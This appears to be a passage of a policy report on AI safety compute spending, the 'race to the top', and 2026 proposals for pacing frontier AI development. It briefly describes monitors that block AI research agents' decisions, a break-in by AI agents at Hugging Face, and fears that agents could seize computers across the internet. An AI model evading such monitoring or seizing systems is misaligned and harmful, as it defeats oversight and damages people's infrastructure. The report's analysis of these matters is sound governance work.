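Anthropic published the 6 percent figure, along with other measurements, on 17 September 2026, days after Amodei called for developers to slow down together. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic reported how it divides its compute partly because outsiders can check compute more easily than most other inputs to research.

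EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic spent on AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and research driven by AI used about 12 percent. These percentages leave out the chips that serve customers. Research took about 80 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so 6 percent of research compute would be a little under 5 percent of all its compute.

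At the rate of the first half of the year, 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute costs about $22 million a week, or almost $1.2 billion a year. OpenAI promised a fifth of its 2023 chips to safety work, which would have cost about $235 million a year at later rental prices. Anthropic also spends a larger share of its total compute on safety than the 1 to 2 percent that the New Yorker reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team, although other OpenAI teams worked on safety too.

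A single week is weak evidence because the total number of research chips can change quickly. If a training run using 40 of every 100 research chips ended and Anthropic used those chips to serve customers for a week, the safety share would rise from 6 to 10 percent, even though safety researchers had no more chips than before. A large new training run would lower the share. Anthropic also chose which week to report, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the number. METR's planned check might have confirmed it, but Anthropic dropped the check.

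The share also depends on what counts as safety, such as whether to include the AI systems that monitor Anthropic's own research agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that one monitoring system blocked roughly 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and people review the 50 or so most serious. OpenAI's monitoring adds about a fifth to the compute of the work it covers. If Anthropic's adds the same proportion, monitoring its AI-driven research would take about 2 percent of research compute. Moving that amount into or out of the safety category could change the reported 6 percent share by a third.

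*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes that auditors classify doubtful cases as capabilities work, because a company under a limit would relabel whatever it could. Under that rule, the reported safety share would usually be too low. This bias is acceptable for enforcing a legal limit, but it makes the share a poor measure of how much different companies care about safety. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues for regular reports verified by independent auditors. A series of these reports would show whether 6 percent was typical and whether the share was rising or falling.

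### Does safety research need less compute?

Anthropic warned that the 6 percent does not represent its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. This point has some merit, since researchers can look for deception in a finished model without training it again. In Anthropic's test of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, its agents beat two human researchers using only $18,000 of compute. The company's weekly safety compute would pay for more than a thousand such projects.

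But OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on the same problem and still ran short of chips. The agents' method, which needed little compute, also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and finding out which methods do takes large experiments. Safety research will probably need more compute as AI agents do more of it, because they run on the same chips as everything else. If safety researchers get far fewer agents than their colleagues, their work will fall behind even if everyone works equally hard.

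### A smaller share of a growing total

If research compute grows as fast as Anthropic's compute spending, which Josh You put at fourfold a year, safety compute doubles every year even if the safety share halves. The table starts from 100 units of research compute:

| Year | Research compute | Safety share | Safety compute | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 6% | 6 | 94 |
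| 1 | 400 | 3% | 12 | 388 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1.5% | 24 | 1,576 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 0.75% | 48 | 6,352 |

Anthropic has grown so fast that almost any safety share would have meant an increase in dollars spent on safety. Even if a quarter of the $433 million it spent on compute in 2023 had gone to safety, that would have been $108 million. Five percent of its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026 is about $2 billion a year.

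Whether twice the safety compute is enough depends on how much harder safety gets as models improve. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, doubling safety compute while capability compute grows fourfold multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by

2^α × 4^(−θβ)

where α and β are the returns to safety and capability compute, and θ measures that growing difficulty. With all three at 0.5, the result is exactly 1, so the developer is as safe as before. If θ is 1.5, the odds halve every year. A company that reports rising safety spending may therefore be standing still or getting more dangerous, and the spending figures alone cannot tell anyone which.

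### The race to the top

Amodei has long defended Anthropic's place at the frontier with what he calls a "race to the top". The idea is that when a leading company adopts a safeguard and shows that it can still compete, rivals have a reason to match it, and the voluntary practice may become an industry standard or a law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October reply to a critic in which Amodei wrote that these forces are "hugely more effective" when the company behind them is at the frontier.

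The Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of the idea, and the early results were good. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later added classifiers against biological weapons. GovAI says such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These laws are the most durable result, because a company cannot drop a legal duty when a rival speeds up.

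None of this proves that Anthropic caused other companies to adopt safety frameworks. OpenAI was already writing about the dangers of advanced AI in 2023 and might have produced a framework anyway. The companies also mostly copied the measures that cost far less than stopping a training run, namely publishing rules and filtering questions about viruses.

Later changes went the other way. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to lower some safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without them. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had started the practice, made its strictest measures depend on competitors too. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.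 People disagree about whether that makes AI less safe, but it shows that leading companies can follow one another in dropping restrictions as well as in adopting them.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed Astra partly because of the hacking threshold in its own framework. If OpenAI took the idea of such thresholds from Anthropic, Anthropic's example influenced a rival even after Anthropic had weakened its own commitment. But the break-in at Hugging Face may have mattered much more to OpenAI's decision than Anthropic's example did.

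Defenders of the strategy also tend to leave out that a careful company at the frontier is one more competitor. In Gan's model, going from two racing developers to three raises the risk of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. To bring it back down to about 54 percent, a careful third company would have to persuade every developer, itself included, to increase its safety share fivefold. These numbers rest on assumptions, and two developers without a careful rival might be more reckless than Gan supposes. Still, if a third racer adds that much risk, persuading OpenAI to publish a framework would fall far short of offsetting it.

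### The critics and Amodei's reply

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the central charge is that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop the unilateral pause. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, safety researchers, and people who want AI to advance faster. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

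Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had made a similar complaint in September. He resigned and said that Anthropic and OpenAI both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). This is one person's account, but he had spent three years doing research at the two companies.

Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei replied to in October, had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed hard to reconcile with its warnings. They included compute deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the end of the pause commitment, and a draft law that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Another was Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

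Amodei answered that the compute deals and research spending were ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. He defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other items better, including the remark about second place. He then gave his own list of choices that had cost Anthropic money or political support:

- It backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular.
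- It put unusually strict biological filters on its models.
- It delayed Mythos.
- It quarrelled with the US Department of War.
- It refuses to sell to companies based in China.
- It gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz accepts that these came at substantial cost but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. For example, a chip shortage may have contributed to the limited release of Mythos, and keeping Chinese companies out also weakens competitors. Strict biological filters are the more convincing sacrifice, because they can block harmless questions from paying scientists and bring in no obvious revenue.

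The two sides disagree more about how to judge Anthropic than about the facts. Amodei compares Anthropic with a company that cared only about profit, and by that standard it has done a lot. The signatories ask whether anyone should build such systems at the present speed, and the good Anthropic has done doesn't settle that question. Anthropic says it would slow down if others did, and Amodei has proposed laws that would apply to every frontier developer. That position is consistent, but it makes Anthropic's speed depend on what its rivals do.

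### How other developers compare

Nobody can yet rank developers by what they spend on safety, and OpenAI's 2026 reports on research and security give no share to set beside Anthropic's. The nearest substitute is a set of grades. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for existential risks, governance and information sharing. They worked from public data and from what the companies told them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives these scores:

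| Company | Grade | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. No company got an A in any area. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, also signed the statement against Anthropic. His signature is consistent with Anthropic's lead, since the best of nine companies can still be unsafe.

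The ranking roughly fits the theory that developers who are behind take more risks. The three companies with failing grades all had less compute than the leaders, and xAI's rank fell as it was losing ground to Anthropic and OpenAI. But companies score higher on the index for publishing policies and test results, and a richer company can afford more people to produce them. Mistral, a French company, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Users can also remove such controls, so the reviewers had some reason to mark these models down. The grades mostly reflect what companies do and disclose, and a company could improve its grade considerably without giving its safety researchers more compute.

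## Plans to slow all developers at once

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Each could have slowed their own company alone, but they called for common rules because a developer that slows alone bears most of the burden and prevents little of the danger.

In Gan's model, if one of the three developers cuts its capability research from 50 to 10 percent of its compute, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 68 percent, and that developer loses much of its chance of winning. If all three make the same cut, the probability falls to 52 percent and none falls behind the others. A company can therefore sincerely want a slower race and still refuse to slow down first. Axios described this in July as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating even though all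 would gain if everyone cooperated.

A company can also ask for a common rule without wanting one. If it expects Congress to do nothing, it gets credit for caution without giving anything up, so its actions in the meantime are better evidence of what it wants than its request is.

Four plans from 2026 aim to slow all developers at once. Employees of AI companies wrote an open letter, Dario Amodei set out a plan in two essays, and the White House drew up an accord. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to limit and disclose the compute used for capability research.

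| Plan | Binds | Limits | Who checks | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | Nothing yet | Nobody | None |
| Amodei's essays, September and November | Frontier developers, if Congress acts; so far only Anthropic, by choice | Use of a new model to develop the next one, for 60–90 days (14 at Anthropic) | Outside evaluators inside each company | Revenue-based fines in Anthropic's June proposal; none for its voluntary steps |
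| White House accord, September | Six companies, by choice | Nothing | Outside auditors and board committees | None |
| Dean and Larsen, November | Frontier developers | Share of compute for capability research | An outside auditor, using the company's logs | Legal liability for false reports |

### The employees' letter

More than 1,100 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which was published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research in case the world ever needs them, but did not ask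 anyone to slow down yet.

Their employers had already moved in this direction. In June, Anthropic asked AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). OpenAI endorsed the letter and said AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would have to pace it.

The argument for starting with tools is that they take time to build. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, warns that without groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate when they need to or use much worse methods. That seems right, since nobody can enforce a limit on something they can't measure. But the letter didn't commit any company to spend more on safety, do less capability research or publish anything.

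### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

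He had opposed the calls for a pause in 2023 because he didn't see what researchers would do with the extra time. Models at the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught little about the dangers. Today's models misbehave in revealing ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

The September plan has three steps:

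1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

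Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately and has since begun working with evaluators.

On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to pace development. He would let the government block risky training. Under the speed limit, a developer that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one.

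Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was more specific about scope and penalties. Its rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. The government could block dangerous releases and impose fines based on a company's worldwide revenue, which would rise with repeated violations.

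The waiting period would slow research much less than Amodei's own goal seems to require. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the latest forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Each day of waiting produced an average of 2.6 days of delay in the shorter case and 2.1 in the longer one, so a full year of delay would probably take a wait of more than 170 days for every new model. The figures depend on a speculative forecast, but a developer that releases better models every few months will lose little by using the last one for a while longer.

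As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Safety researchers can use the new model from the first day. This early access could be more valuable than the delay, because for two weeks they would have a better research assistant than their colleagues who work on capabilities. But Anthropic has not promised them more chips to run it on.

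In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. He assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before the most dangerous point. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and research would continue throughout.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh. This is a larger sacrifice for a company that had only just tied with OpenAI, though Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect much harm to the business.

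Amodei still opposes a full pause. He considers it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes that companies can develop AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it. Amodei and critics such as Häggström disagree mainly on this point. A few extra months of safety research would help a lot if careful development is likely to work, but if nobody yet knows how to control such systems, the extra months help only if researchers learn how in time.

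### The White House accord

President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation. About two weeks later, on 29 September, he hosted the heads of the largest AI companies and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

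The accord is one page long. Each company agrees to four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

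The six AI companies that signed the safety accord with Trump will meet regularly to set safety standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and companies do not have to publish what their auditors find. Its text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

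The accord could raise safety spending, because auditors and new internal teams cost money and may find problems that a company then has to fix. Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, and that faster development could undo part of the benefit. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and developers kept the same pace, the risk in the model would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But developers would respond to the lower risk by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

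Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both brought in outside evaluators, as the third layer requires. Anthropic had promised to do so more than two weeks before it signed, so its decision cannot be credited to the accord. Outsiders know much less about whether the other signatories have acted.

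### A limit on capability research

Dean and Larsen would limit the share of its compute that a developer puts into making models more capable. Their accounting works as follows:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours it used and who started it. For research jobs the log includes the code and data. When a model answers questions, the log includes which model it was and how many tokens it processed.
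2. The company converts all chip hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. It then divides the jobs into capability work and everything else, using AI systems and human reviewers. A job that helps both capability and safety counts as capability work. So does running a model internally to write code for capability experiments.
4. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the shares, its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, which it picks at random, with larger projects more likely to come up.
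5. An outside auditor checks the report.

They give an example of a developer before and after such a limit:

| Share of all compute | No limit | With the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else | 15% | 29% |

The 66 percent includes 2 percent for customer conversations that the developer later trains on. "Everything else" covers idle chips, the classifiers that check for misuse, and research that does not improve capability. This research starts at 4 percent. If idle compute stays at 7 percent and the classifiers grow in line with customer use, about 12 percent would be left for it after the cut, which would triple the compute available for safety. But the limit does not require this, and a company could give all the extra chips to customers.

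Of the four plans, this one would slow capability research the most. By Greenblatt's formula, a cut from 66 to 20 percent would slow discovery to 58 percent of its former pace if people did all the research. If AI did all of it, the pace would fall to 30 percent, because the limit also covers the chips that run the AI researchers. Gan's figures imply that if all three developers made this cut, the risk of catastrophe would fall from about 78 percent to a little over 60 percent.

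The effect would wear off as developers added chips. With compute growing fourfold a year, a developer would be back to its original amount of capability compute in

12 × ln(66/20) / ln(4) ≈ 10 months

and would have more than before after that. Better methods would shorten this further. A lasting slowdown would therefore need a limit that tightens every year, or one on the amount of capability compute rather than its share.

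How far the reports can be trusted depends on the consequences of misreporting. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires developers to publish, then moving as soon as possible to financial statements or new regulation with serious liability. A chief executive who could face penalties for a false figure has good reason to check it. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown if companies had a strong incentive to misreport, but they think extra auditing could keep the error at around 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports a 20 percent share might really be using up to 26 percent, still far below 66 percent.

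The reports would be useful even without a limit, because companies are more willing to hold back when they can see what their rivals are doing. The logs would also help enforce Amodei's waiting period, because they show which model each internal job used and what the job was for.

Dean and Larsen published the proposal on 17 November, and no limit of this kind was in force by early December. Anthropic's account of one week in July is the closest thing to their reports.

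### Would a common limit protect today's leaders?

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to benefit themselves, often by hindering competitors. Karpf (2026) raises a similar concern in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though he wants regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

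Amodei's motives are hard to judge from outside. The effects of each limit are easier to work out, and they differ.

An equal limit on the share of compute that developers can use for capability research would protect the lead of whoever has the most chips. With a 20 percent limit at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had 0.38 gigawatts for this research and Anthropic 0.28, so OpenAI's 36 percent lead in total compute would have become a 36 percent lead in research compute. In reality, Anthropic probably had about as much research compute as OpenAI because it gave research a larger share, which the limit would have prevented. Regulators could instead allow every developer the same amount of capability compute, but the companies with the most chips would have to make the largest cuts and would probably resist.

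A waiting period does much less to protect the leader. A wait of 60 to 90 days takes away part of the head start a leader gets by using its best model privately to build the next one. If every developer waits equally long, the one with the best model loses the most.

Exemptions for smaller developers also weaken the charge of regulatory capture. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each used roughly half of the 10^25 operations at which Anthropic's June rules would begin to apply, yet they scored within about four points of GPT-5. Developers like these could keep catching up while the leaders slowed down, and a company that only cared about protecting its position would be unlikely to want that. But the exemptions also make the rules less useful for safety, since they wouldn't cover some models that are nearly as capable. Regulators cannot fully avoid this trade-off, because the more developers a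 limit covers, the more it prevents newcomers from overtaking the leaders.

### Competition law

American antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and they base this mainly on the fact that the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent all other paying subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

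The worry behind such laws is reasonable here. Even companies that cared nothing about safety could profit by jointly cutting research, one of their largest costs, and selling the spare computing capacity. Customers would get more capacity now but wait longer for better models. Gan's model contains no prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain or lose overall.

Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The companies appear to have since sought a broader exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about one that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

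Plans to slow all developers at once have found little support. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, because an agreement among developers could fill the gap until a law passes. But *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

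Some cooperation may already be legal. A November debate in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was about whether existing law is enough to separate genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion, or whether companies need special protection. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which courts weigh the benefits and harms of certain research ventures and standard-setting instead of automatically condemning them. That approach might protect an agreement on how to test models, but an agreement on how fast to improve them is much closer to what the law forbids. Even the meetings under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

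A law passed by Congress would largely solve this problem, since a company that obeys a legal limit has not conspired with anyone. The plaintiffs do not object to companies that lobby for regulation or slow down on their own. The legal risk is therefore a good reason to prefer legislation to a private agreement, but it does little to excuse a company that does nothing, because no antitrust law prevents a developer from acting on its own to adopt a waiting period or publish its compute shares.

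### Developers outside the agreement

A limit that binds only American companies lets developers elsewhere catch up. Chinese models have trailed the frontier by about seven months on average. If the leaders halved their speed and Chinese developers kept theirs, the Chinese developers would catch up after 14 months. By then, the leaders would be seven months behind where they would otherwise have been.

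An American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers somewhat too, since they would have fewer new methods to copy and weaker models to learn from.

The 60-day wait looks feasible because a delay of about four months fits within a seven-month lead. But Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, longer than the present lead. He would need either a much longer lead or China's participation, and he is pursuing both. He wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it negotiates with China about safety. Anthropic thinks stricter controls could bring a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is about as much time as he hopes to gain. If the controls failed, the United States could not slow down for that long without giving up its lead.

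Verification would be harder between the United States and China than between American companies, because neither government is likely to welcome foreign evaluators into its best laboratories. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each country respond to an accident, but it would not limit how fast either develops AI.
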